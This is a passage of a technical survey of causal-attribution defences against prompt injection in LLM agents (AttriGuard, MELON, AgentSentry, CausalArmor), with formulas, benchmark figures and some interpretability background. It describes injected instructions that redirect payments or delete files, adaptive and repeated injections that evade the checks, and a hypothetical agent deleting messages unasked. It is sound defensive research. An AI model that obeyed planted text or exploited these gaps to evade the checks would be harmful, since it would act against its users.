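AttriGuard blocks the original call if the second run doesn't use the same tool, and allows it if the second run makes an identical call. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a judge model decides. The judge sees only the user's request and the calls being compared. It should accept a summary with different wording but reject a payment to a different account. When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to keep to the user's task, then continues.

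A simpler design would run the agent on the rewritten text alone. In a trial by He and colleagues with GPT-4.1-mini, this design stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 61.8% of its tasks when no attack was present, compared with 70.6% under AttriGuard. Rewriting can lose details that the tools need, so AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking.

### The control effect and its missing reference

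The quantity that He and colleagues would ideally measure is the "control effect" of the tool outputs on a proposed call $c$ at step $t$:

$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the model proposes the call in its actual context, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the same probability in a reference context, where the tool outputs still contain the facts the task needs but no longer steer the agent. If the model proposes the misdirected payment with probability 0.80 in the actual context and 0.04 in the reference context, the control effect is $\log 20$, or about 3.0.

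The control effect is the logarithm of a relative risk, so it also gives a lower bound on the probability of necessity, $1 - e^{-CE}$, which is 0.95 in this example. The cause here is the steering content of all the tool outputs, since nobody has identified a particular planted line. The control effect would be the same if the probability of the call fell from 0.02 to 0.001, so a high value doesn't mean the model was likely to make the call.

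Nobody can construct the reference context exactly. To remove only the cues that drove the payment, an engineer would have to know which parts of the email drove it, which is what the control effect is meant to reveal. AttriGuard avoids this circularity by rewriting all tool outputs under the same rules, whatever call is being tested. This rewriting only approximates the reference context and can remove too little or too much.

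With only the first stage of rewriting, 12.2% of attacks of one type still succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini. The third stage can remove facts along with the pressure to act. One example in its instructions rewrites a sentence that tells the reader to send a link to Morgan before enabling an account. The new version mentions only enabling the account, leaving out the link and Morgan's name. A legitimate call that needed those details would also disappear from the rerun, and AttriGuard would attribute the call to steering.

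The second stage has a similar complication because the auxiliary model is told to delete any passage framed as a message to the AI assistant. Two of the four fixed attacks in the experiments take this form, so the test comes close to deleting the injection in those cases. AttriGuard's success against these two attacks is therefore weak evidence that rewording alone removes an injection's influence.

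AttriGuard also can't observe either probability through a typical commercial interface, so it runs a single replay and checks whether the call appears. One replay can't distinguish a call whose probability fell to 0.04 from one that remained fairly likely but happened not to appear. Even when He and colleagues set the models' sampling to be as predictable as possible, they saw some variation between runs.

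### Results on two benchmarks

He and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. They used AgentDojo's 944 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal, but excluded 62 as outside AttriGuard's purpose. In these, either the attacker wanted only to change what the agent wrote, or the user had told the agent to do whatever some editable text said. Excluding the second kind removes the cases where it is hardest to separate the user's wishes from the text's influence.

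On the remaining 882 pairings, AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for all four models and all four fixed attacks. Without a defence, the average ASR was 16.9% for Gemini and 15.5% for Llama. He and colleagues report that AttriGuard reduced task completion by about 3%, but the effect varied widely. Without attacks, Llama's completion rate fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, while Gemini's rose from 57.6% to 67.4%. They estimate that AttriGuard roughly doubles the agent's token use. That estimate excludes the auxiliary model's work, and total running time nearly tripled for both Gemini and Llama.

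Results were weaker on Agent Security Bench, a second set of simulated agent tasks from which He and colleagues sampled 400 attacks. The average ASR fell from 87.9% to 40.4% with GPT-4.1-mini, and only from 43.9% to 38.2% with Llama. He and colleagues say this is because the benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. AttriGuard attributes such calls to the user and allows them.

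When attackers knew about AttriGuard and adapted to it, their attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% on Llama. In the same test on Gemini, attacks against MELON, an earlier defence, succeeded in 82.0% of cases. The test had only 61 cases, so AttriGuard's 6.6% represents four successful attacks and is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 16%. Every successful attack against AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable step in the user's own task.

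Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a rival group, obtained less favourable results when they tested AttriGuard on three other models in *AgentSentry*. Average ASRs were between 1.5% and 7.3%. Some of the difference may arise because their tests include attacks that only change the agent's wording, such as making it recommend a hotel. That doesn't explain why AttriGuard also intervened in 21% to 26% of tasks that contained no attack. An independent audit of AttriGuard, discussed with CausalArmor below, doesn't have the rival group's conflict of interest.

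Frequent false alarms may reduce task completion only modestly, because the agent can often recover from a blocked call. With Qwen3-Max, AttriGuard intervened in 23 of 97 attack-free tasks, but the completion rate fell by only nine percentage points. False alarms matter more to an investigator than to a user, since each one attributes a legitimate call to an attack. He and colleagues acknowledge that long tasks make false alarms more likely. Some of the travel tasks need up to 18 calls. If each legitimate call independently had a 98% chance of being allowed, only about 70% of 18-call tasks would finish without a false alarm.

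### What a surviving call shows

He and colleagues label each call either "intent-supported", if the user's task justifies it given what has happened so far, or "observation-driven", if it depends on influence from the tool outputs beyond what the task warrants. AttriGuard assigns these labels by checking whether the agent still makes the call when rerun with weakened tool outputs, but the agent can repeat a call for reasons unrelated to the user's intent.

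#### Influence through earlier actions

Suppose the planted line leads the assistant to write in its plan that the supplier has a new account, and then to look up the invoice amount. The lookup is harmless and passes AttriGuard's test. When the assistant later proposes the payment, AttriGuard rewrites the supplier's email but leaves the assistant's plan unchanged, because the model's text is part of its past actions.

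In a hypothetical case, the payment has a probability of 0.80 in the original run and 0.70 when the outputs are weakened but the plan remains. If the outputs had been weakened from the start, the assistant would not have written that plan, and the probability would be 0.05. The total effect of the steering text is therefore 0.75, but the replay could detect a fall of only 0.10. With past actions as the mediator, that 0.10 is the pure direct effect plus the interaction, and the 0.65 that the replay misses is the pure indirect effect.

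AttriGuard tests every call, so an injection that works through an earlier harmful call should fail at that call. But because it holds past actions fixed, it can miss attacks that work through earlier steps that look legitimate, or through text the agent writes to itself. Zhang and colleagues tested 96 longer attacks, which took effect after a delay, through stored memory or through fragments spread across several sources. Of these, 71 succeeded against AttriGuard. In half of the 96, the agent sent a message to the recipient the user wanted, but earlier steps had collected material the user had not asked it to include. The final call would look much the same with or without the attack. The total doesn't show how many attacks succeeded because AttriGuard holds past actions fixed, but it is what one would expect if this weakness mattered.

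#### Harm from the model's own disposition

Suppose that the assistant's model tends to delete old messages after paying invoices, although nobody asks it to. Rewriting the emails wouldn't prevent the deletion, so it would appear in both runs. AttriGuard would then treat it as intent-supported and allow it, even though the user never wanted it. The judge model's instructions describe any action that also appears in the second run as "BENIGN by definition".

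This limits what an investigator can conclude from the label, though it isn't a fault in a defence built to stop injections. Survival shows, at most, that the call didn't depend on the steering content that the rewriting removed. It doesn't show whether the user authorized the call, so there are four possible combinations of survival and authorization.

| | Call survives | Call disappears |
|---|---|---|
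| User authorized it | Ordinary tool use | Delegated work, or a rewrite that lost a needed detail |
| User did not authorize it | The model's own tendency, false information, or influence through earlier actions | An injection that worked as a command |

AttriGuard's two labels fit only the top left and bottom right cells of this table. False information belongs in the bottom left because the rewriting is meant to preserve facts. If the supplier's email lists the attacker's account as the current one, without any instruction, the weakened version will list the same account. To distinguish the explanations in that cell, investigators would have to remove the suspect content before the agent first reads it and rerun the whole task many times. If the deletions continued in those runs, the supplier's email could not be their cause.

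### Masking the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, reversed the experiment by keeping the tool outputs and replacing the user's request. They reasoned that once an injection has taken over, the agent's next action depends very little on what the user asked for. In symbols, with $O'_{1:t}$ for tool outputs that contain an injection,

$$P(A_{t+1} \mid T, A_{1:t}, O'_{1:t}) \approx P(A_{t+1} \mid O'_{1:t})$$

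MELON runs the model a second time after masking the input: it removes past actions, gathers all tool outputs into one block and replaces the user's request with a stock prompt. One version of the prompt is "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." MELON stops the agent if the model proposes a tool call in the original run that closely resembles one from a masked run. It compares each new call with those from all the masked runs so far, because the model may finish the user's task in the original run before starting the attacker's.

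With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average ASR on AgentDojo from 16.1% to 0.24%. However, because MELON stopped the whole run, the agent completed only 32.9% of user tasks under the most effective attack, compared with 54.1% when it had no defence. With Llama 3.3 70B, MELON's average ASR was 1.3% in the original tests but 10.5% in those of He and colleagues, who used a partly different set of attacks.

In terms of the task graph, MELON tests whether the user's request directly affects the next call when the tool outputs are held at their actual values. Because it also drops past actions, it measures the combined effect of the request and the history. MELON treats a missing effect as a sign of attack, but a call can have two sufficient causes. A genuine invoice containing "please pay by Friday" could prompt a payment in the masked run, even though the user's request would have produced the same payment.

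MELON flagged nine of 97 attack-free tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks rather than errors. As attribution, the flags are half right, because the outside text did determine the action but the user had authorized the agent to follow it.

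MELON would also misattribute actions that come from the model's own disposition. If the model deletes messages whatever anyone asks of it, the deletion should also appear in the masked run, and MELON would report an injection. AttriGuard would attribute the deletion to the user, and neither defence can attribute it to the model.

### Locating the change of control

AgentSentry combines the two approaches. Each time a tool returns output, it can compare up to four versions of the agent's next step. In each version, the model receives either the real request or a neutral one, together with either the original tool content or a purified copy that keeps facts but removes instructions. None of the calls proposed in these tests takes effect.

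With the real request, comparing original and purified content measures much the same effect as AttriGuard, namely how steering text influences the next call given everything the agent has already done. With the neutral request, the comparison measures what that text can do when the user has asked for nothing in particular. This improves on MELON because it includes a control, the neutral request with purified content. If a call still appears there, the removed instructions can't have produced it.

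A deletion that appeared in all four versions would therefore suggest that the cause was the model, or facts left in the purified text. AgentSentry doesn't use the comparison this way. Its attribution test raises an alarm only when purification makes a difference, although a separate authorization check might still stop the deletion.

One formulation of AgentSentry calls the neutral-request comparison an "indirect effect" and adds it to a direct effect to get the total effect of the user's request. This isn't mediation in the usual sense, because the reruns use stored tool content. The request cannot change this content, so none of the request's effect can pass through it. The sum also fails in the most important case, when an injection has taken over completely and the harmful call always appears with the original content, whatever the request, and never with purified content. The request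 then has no effect, but the supposed direct and indirect effects are 0 and 1, which sum to 1. The detector can still work because its alarm doesn't depend on the sum.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, repeated tests showed that planted text changed an agent's proposed action only at the third tool return. A user asked for help scheduling a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email and forward it to the attacker. After the first two returns, the neutral-request runs already pursued the attacker's goal, so the text could have steered a less focused agent from the start. The real agent was still looking up a contact and creating the event, and it proposed the same calls when AgentSentry purified the content. After the third return, the agent proposed reading the unread email, but it no longer did so when the content was purified.

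In its developers' tests, AgentSentry stopped all 949 AgentDojo attacks on each of three models and intervened in 2% to 5% of attack-free tasks. It also holds past actions fixed within each test, so a single comparison can miss influence already in the history. AgentSentry therefore looks for trends across successive tool returns. Of the 96 longer attacks, 11 succeeded against it. The trend check helped most with the 48 in which the final recipient was correct but earlier steps had gathered too much. Seven of those succeeded with the check and 43 without it.

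## CausalArmor: weighing the user's influence against the tool's

AttriGuard and AgentSentry test a proposed call by querying the agent again and seeing what it does. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, February 2026), from a team at Google and Seoul National University, instead measures how much the user's request and each tool output contribute to the call's probability. When an agent sends an email or moves money in the course of ordinary work, the user's request should contribute more than any tool output. After a successful injection, the request hardly matters and one piece of outside text accounts for most of the probability. Before each risky call, CausalArmor checks for this reversal, which Kim and colleagues call a "dominance shift".

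### Scoring the request and each tool result

CausalArmor checks only calls to privileged tools, which write, send or execute something. It lets searches and reads through. For a privileged call $Y$ in context $C$, it computes a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each tool result. The score for a piece of context $X$ is the fall in the call's log-probability when $X$ is missing:

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

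Most commercial models don't reveal the probability of a chosen call, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes all the scores in one batch.

Suppose the planted line in the supplier's email is an instruction to delete the user's archive folder, and the assistant proposes a call that would do so. The call has a probability of 0.80 in the full context, 0.76 without the user's request and 0.02 without the supplier's email. The request's score is $\log(0.80/0.76)$, about 0.05, and the email's score is $\log(0.80/0.02)$, about 3.7. Like AttriGuard's control effect, the email's score gives a lower bound on the probability of necessity, here 0.975.

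Scores tend to be larger for longer calls, so CausalArmor divides each one by the number of tokens in the call, $|Y|$, to get $\bar{\Delta}_X = \Delta_X / |Y|$. If the deletion takes 20 tokens, the request scores about 0.003 and the email about 0.18. CausalArmor flags a tool result $S$ when

$$\bar{\Delta}_S(Y) > \bar{\Delta}_U(Y) - \tau$$

where $U$ is the user's request and $\tau$ is a margin that the operator chooses. At the default of zero, CausalArmor flags any tool result that outscores the request. A higher margin flags more results, and a high enough one flags them all. Length normalization makes no difference at the default, because it divides both sides by the same number. It matters only when an operator wants some other margin to mean the same thing for short and long calls.

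Kim and colleagues expect an attack to produce a sharp spike in one tool result's score, but the rule doesn't require one. Suppose the assistant's model tends to delete folders whatever it has read. The request and all the emails might then score close to zero, and whether CausalArmor flagged an email for something the model does anyway would depend on a trivial difference in scores.

### What follows a flag

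When CausalArmor flags a call, it has the agent propose a new one rather than simply blocking the first. Before that, a sanitizer, which is another language model, rewrites the flagged tool result to remove instructions and keep facts. CausalArmor gives the sanitizer the user's request and the proposed tool to help it tell instructions from facts. It then replaces the agent's written reasoning after the flagged result with a placeholder. The agent's new call runs without a second check.

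Kim and colleagues give an example of why the agent's earlier reasoning must be hidden too. A user told an agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice about a rent increase. An attacker had added a claim that the file was in preview mode and that the full version required a payment. When the defence cleaned only the file, the agent's earlier note about having to pay remained in the context, and the agent sent the money. When the defence also hid the note, the agent updated the rent as the user wanted. Averaged over all models and attacks, the attack success rate was 0.29% when the defence hid the reasoning and 1.75% when it did not.

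Like AttriGuard, CausalArmor can still miss influence that passes through the agent's own text. Its published algorithm computes the scores with the agent's reasoning included and removes that reasoning only after a flag. If the agent has already written that it must pay, removing the landlord's notice may barely lower the probability of the payment, so the notice could go unflagged. To avoid this, a third-party software package, also called *CausalArmor*, hides the reasoning before scoring.

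### The risk bound and its two assumptions

Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds at any point in a run of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{mal}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}_{mal}|$ is the number of malicious calls available to the agent. The term $\beta$ comes from assuming that the model is competent, meaning that with the sanitized text removed entirely, the log-probability of the call the user wants exceeds that of every malicious call by at least $\beta > 0$. The term $\gamma$ comes from assuming that sanitizing works, meaning that whatever remains of the flagged text supports the user's call more than any malicious one, by at least $\gamma$. Adding the two gaps limits each malicious call to a probability of at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$ at each step, and summing over calls and steps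 gives the bound.

With ten steps, five malicious calls and a combined gap of 8, the bound is about 1.7%. If the combined gap is only 3, the bound is about 250%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%.

The bound doesn't cover detection. Its formula doesn't include the margin $\tau$, and if CausalArmor misses an injection, the injected text isn't sanitized and the second assumption fails. The evidence for the assumptions is also indirect. Kim and colleagues point out that capable agents complete most tasks when nobody attacks them, and that the influence of flagged text drops sharply after sanitizing, but they did not estimate $\gamma$ for each malicious call.

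### Results on AgentDojo and DoomArena

Kim and colleagues ran AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used the stock attack and two new ones written by Gemini 3 Pro, which imitate a preview notice and a database error. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 2.3% to 32.5%, depending on the model and attack. With CausalArmor, it never exceeded 0.62%.

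CausalArmor stopped about as many attacks as a rival defence that sanitizes every tool output, so its main advantages are that it is faster and lets agents complete more tasks. On attack-free tasks, agents took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long with CausalArmor as with no defence, and 1.8 to 2.4 times as long with the rival. Compared with no defence, task completion with CausalArmor fell from 92.8% to 86.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 89.4% to 82.5% for Claude, but rose from 53.6% to 56.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

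DoomArena is a harder test, in which a second language model plays the attacker. The attacker reads the conversation between a customer and a shop's agent and rewrites the product catalogue in response. Over 115 tasks, each run five times, these attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro 88.9% of the time. CausalArmor reduced this to 3.7%, while task completion without attacks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. A trained classifier reduced the attack success rate to 5.6%, but task completion without attacks fell to 55.1%.

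The DoomArena attacker adapts to the conversation but not to CausalArmor's scores. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew which model computes the scores could tune an injection to evade it, and they advise operators to keep that model secret or change it regularly.

### Two copies of one injection

Suppose the attacker puts the same line in two emails, which the assistant opens with separate tool calls. The deletion has a probability of 0.80 with both copies in the context, 0.78 with only one and 0.02 with neither. Removing one copy lowers the log-probability by $\log(0.80/0.78)$, or about 0.03, so each email gets that score. Removing both lowers it by 3.7. If the user's request still scores 0.05, CausalArmor at its default margin flags neither email. Raising the margin would catch them, but their scores are so close to zero that CausalArmor could then flag harmless results too.

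*CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which attributes the losses of financial agents, calls this situation overdetermination. Either event is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. The low scores are therefore correct for each copy individually. Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that a given copy was necessary between 0.025 and 0.275. But it would be wrong to conclude from the low scores that the attacker had little influence.

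Theories of actual causation handle such cases by testing whether an event makes a difference under some contingency. If one copy is already gone, removing the other lowers the probability from 0.78 to 0.02, a score of about 3.7. Shapley values would split the full effect evenly, giving each copy about 1.8.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested how well leave-one-out attribution works when an attacker repeats an injection. They planted the same instruction five times in long documents and had each attribution method pick the five passages most responsible for Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answer. Only 17% to 21% of the passages that leave-one-out picked contained the instruction. Testing each passage without the rest of the document raised this to at least 94%.

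But testing each passage on its own fails when an injection needs two parts. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one text gives Bob's favourite phrase and another tells the model to output it. With GPT-4o-mini, testing passages individually found only 14% of the malicious passages in such attacks. TracLLM found 95% by scoring groups of passages in combination, keeping the most influential groups and splitting them further. Leave-one-out overcounts the influence of such passages, whereas it undercounts the influence of copies. If both parts are essential and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.02 when either is missing, each part scores 3.7, and the scores add up to twice the total effect.

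CausalArmor can detect a repeated injection when all the copies are in one tool result, because it removes a whole result at a time. If one call returns the entire inbox, both copies disappear together and the result scores 3.7. AttriGuard also handles copies in separate results, because it rewrites all tool outputs at once. Kim and colleagues argue that an attack split across several texts usually has a "causal bottleneck", a decisive passage that turns the accumulated material into an order to act. That is plausible for an instruction in fragments, but a repeated instruction has no single bottleneck. They suggest testing groups of tool results in future work.

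Low scores can also lead investigators to blame the model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that treats context with low leave-one-out scores as material the model learned in training. If a text appears twice and removing either copy alone leaves the probability unchanged, both copies are classified as things the model already knew. An investigator who reasoned this way about the deleted folder would mistake a repeated injection for a disposition. Backup components inside a transformer can make activation patching results misleading in a similar way.

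### Scores from a model that did not act

CausalArmor's scores measure how Gemma's probabilities change, even though Gemma didn't propose the call. Suppose one agent follows nearly every injection and another follows one in a thousand. If both propose the same deletion in the same context, both calls get the same scores, because the scores depend only on the context, the call and Gemma. The scores therefore don't indicate which agent is more disposed to obey planted text.

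Kim and colleagues justify using a smaller proxy model by citing *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024). *AttriBoT* compared leave-one-out scores from Llama models of different sizes on answers that the largest, with 70 billion parameters, had given to questions about supplied documents. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the largest model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. These comparisons covered only one model family and used documents without injections. CausalArmor uses Google's Gemma to score calls by Gemini, also from Google, and by Claude, from a different company. Two models that agree about which paragraph answers a question may still respond very differently to an injected instruction.

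In July 2026 slides titled *Causal Armor*, Kim and colleagues call the match between proxy and agent the "remaining open question". They can't compute a closed model's scores, so they tested whether proxies catch attacks. Proxies above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. This is good evidence that proxy scores can detect attacks, but it doesn't show that they match the agent's own scores.

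A proxy may catch attacks partly because the text of a call can reveal its source. An attacker's account number appears in both the payment and the planted email, so almost any competent model will assign the payment a much lower probability without that email. If the number has eight random digits, a model that hasn't seen it has about a one in 100 million chance of guessing it. That alone adds 18.4 to the email's score before length normalization, though a genuine supplier's account number would add just as much.

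### The same payment with its details from another source

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) tested how much this matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to pay Alice. If the user includes Alice's account number, the request supplies everything the agent needs. If not, the agent looks the number up with a banking tool and makes the same payment. The tool's output has more influence in the second case, but the user authorized the payment in both.

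To check whether ordinary work includes such lookups, Ahad and colleagues first examined 29 privileged calls from 25 attack-free benchmark tasks. The user's request was the dominant influence 75% of the time when the user had supplied the needed value, but only 17% of the time when the agent had to look it up. These tasks also differed in other ways, so they built 24 matched cases that moved the needed value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result while keeping the call the same. There were six cases each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack.

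They also scored an unauthorized version of each call, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B computed the scores separately. CausalArmor uses Gemma 3 12B. In the table, a negative change means that the balance of influence moved from the request toward the tool output, which CausalArmor treats as a sign of attack.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the value moves to a tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
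| Cases that moved toward attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change when the call becomes unauthorized | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases that moved toward attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases where moving the value had the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The score does respond to attacks, since unauthorized calls looked more suspicious on average with both scorers. But moving a harmless detail had a larger average effect than making the call unauthorized. The difference between the two effects was 0.65 for Llama (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.86) and 0.50 for Gemma (0.18 to 0.82). The value that had moved accounted for 99.7% of the effect of moving the detail with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma.

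At CausalArmor's default margin, the harmless changes altered the decision in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, always from allowing the call to flagging it. Ahad and colleagues then tried every margin that could change a decision. Margins that flagged no authorized calls let through at least 75% of the unauthorized ones with Llama's scores and at least 62.5% with Gemma's.

The score measures influence correctly, because the account number did come from the tool. The mistake is treating influence as evidence about permission. An investigator can conclude from a high score on the supplier's email that the payment depended on something in it. If the user asked the assistant to pay that supplier's invoice, a high score would be normal.

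These results don't show that CausalArmor fails as a defence. A false flag leads to sanitizing rather than refusal, and a good sanitizer will keep Alice's account number, so the payment may still go through. CausalArmor's code was also unavailable, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the scoring from the published description. In a trial of the rebuilt defence with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.4% of attacks succeeded, several times the rates that Kim and colleagues reported for that model. It also flagged 18 of 26 ordinary privileged decisions, though Ahad and colleagues don't claim that those flags made tasks fail. They built the 24 cases to isolate one change, so the percentages from those cases don't predict how often a deployed system would make the same errors. The unauthorized calls are also artificial, because Ahad and colleagues wrote them for the scorers to rate.

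### AttriGuard under the same test

Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard ten times on each authorized and unauthorized call in the matched cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorized calls and 36.3% of unauthorized ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a block rate 36.3 percentage points lower for unauthorized calls to one 14.6 points higher, so the result doesn't show that AttriGuard is stricter with either group overall.

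| Out of 240 calls each | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically as an exact match | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the judge model | 169 | 101 |
| Judge blocked | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls that reached the judge and 66% of the authorized ones. But more than half of the unauthorized calls never reached the judge, because the second query had produced exactly the same call. AttriGuard labels surviving calls "intent-supported", which was wrong in all those cases. Ahad and colleagues could not establish whether planted text that conflicted with the request had led the second query to repeat the unauthorized call.

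AttriGuard did better in live runs, where the agent could continue after a block. Ahad and colleagues ran each of 14 benchmark tasks with no added text, with text that agreed with the user and with text that conflicted. With conflicting text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. They had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorized outcomes more when the text conflicted than when it agreed, but they found the opposite. With conflicting text, the authorized outcome occurred in 38 runs without AttriGuard and 47 with it, though the interval for that difference includes zero. The conflicting text was one fixed instruction, so these runs don't measure AttriGuard's resistance to an attacker who adapts.

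In the conflict runs, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorized outcome, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. AttriGuard also blocked nine authorized proposals, and the user lost the authorized outcome every time. A log that lists only blocks would therefore not show whether the user got the authorized outcome.

Ahad and colleagues also found a fault in the version of AttriGuard they tested. After AttriGuard returned only empty results to the agent, the next group of tool calls could skip its check. This happened to 18 of 168 privileged calls. Most were harmless, but two produced the unauthorized outcome, the same number as in all the defended runs combined. A small patch restored the check. The fault is in the software rather than the method of rerunning an agent, but investigators need to know about it because an unchecked call provides no evidence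 about attribution.

An agent can pass the benchmark's check without achieving the effect the user authorized, as happened in 13 of the 420 live runs. In a separate replay, Ahad and colleagues regenerated a single privileged call and kept the later steps unchanged. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task usually still passed even though the regenerated call usually had a different effect. The model chose the right tool in 22 of those 23, so comparing tool names would not have revealed the change.

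### Checking permission separately

If influence can't show whether a call was authorized, a defence has to check that another way. AgentWatcher finds the most influential passages and has a language model judge them against written rules. In Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, when the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized calls and 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 calls. In a separate 200-input test, it cut the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but task completion fell from 60% to 28%.

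*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, a defence that checks each argument of a call separately. Outside text might be allowed to supply the body of an email but not its recipient. In scenarios built to mix trusted and untrusted text, PACT was the only defence tested that allowed every legitimate call and blocked every attack. Those scenarios included correct labels for each value's origin, which a deployed system would have to infer. Someone would also have to decide which sources may supply each argument, such as whether Alice's account number may come from a bank's list of payees but not from a supplier's email.

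A correct permission check can't detect an attack on a file that the user has told the agent to follow. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) excludes such cases, as He and colleagues did, because the agent uses the same tools and permissions as it would have with the genuine file. Leave-one-out scores would not reliably help either, since the action depends on the file whether or not it is genuine. To tell the difference, investigators need evidence about the file itself, such as a record of who edited it.

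## A circuit in GPT-2: what activation patching measures

AttriGuard and CausalArmor change the text an agent reads. Activation patching changes the model's internal state instead, so it could show which parts of the model an injection acts through. Researchers need to test it on a case where they already know which parts matter before they can judge how far to trust its results. The closest case they have is a simple task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

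### Choosing the right name

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out how the model does it. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

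They traced most of this lead to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice and pass on where it first appeared. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition" heads use this signal to make later heads attend less to John. "Name mover" heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. Two "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

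Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. Wang and colleagues found it by hand, removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones, and described what each group does and at which word. They also used this account to find a new way to make GPT-2 fail. If the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

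The account is incomplete. The 26 heads alone produce 87% of the full model's lead. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's lead. They also left the role of the MLPs mostly unexplained.

### From gender bias to circuits

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced mediation analysis for studying the components of language models. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Then they changed "nurse" to "man" and copied the values of individual neurons from that run into the run on the original sentence. The resulting change in the probabilities is Pearl's indirect effect, called the pure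 indirect effect (PIE) here.

Vig and colleagues tested attention heads on sentences that differed by one pronoun and found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This surprised them in such a non-linear model, and they showed that it required a no-interaction condition. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the separate effects of all the neurons added up to 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3.

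Later researchers used patching to search for circuits. In 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm that automates the search. It starts at the output, tests each incoming connection by patching, and repeats the test on the components that feed the important connections. Most such work gives each component a single score. In June 2026, Vaidvanathan and colleagues showed that this score combines the component's own effect and its interaction with the rest of the model.

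### Restoring a state and corrupting a state

Patching needs a "clean" prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a "corrupted" variant, which doesn't. In the main IOI experiments, the corrupted prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name repeats. These labels can be confusing in injection studies, where the injected prompt produces the harmful behaviour and is therefore the "clean" one. Here, "original" means the prompt that produces the behaviour.

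*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. In denoising, an investigator runs the corrupted prompt, restores one component to its state from the original run, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. In noising, the investigator runs the original prompt, corrupts one component, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears.

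Let $a$ be the original prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one and $M$ the component's state. $Y(a', M(a))$ is then the outcome when the model reads the corrupted prompt but the component has its original state. The two experiments measure

$$\text{denoising: } Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') = PIE$$

$$\text{noising: } Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = NIE$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

$$NIE - PIE = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a') = INT$$

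Denoising therefore measures the PIE, and noising measures the PIE plus the interaction. In the constructed email case, denoising gave 0.08 and noising gave 0.68.

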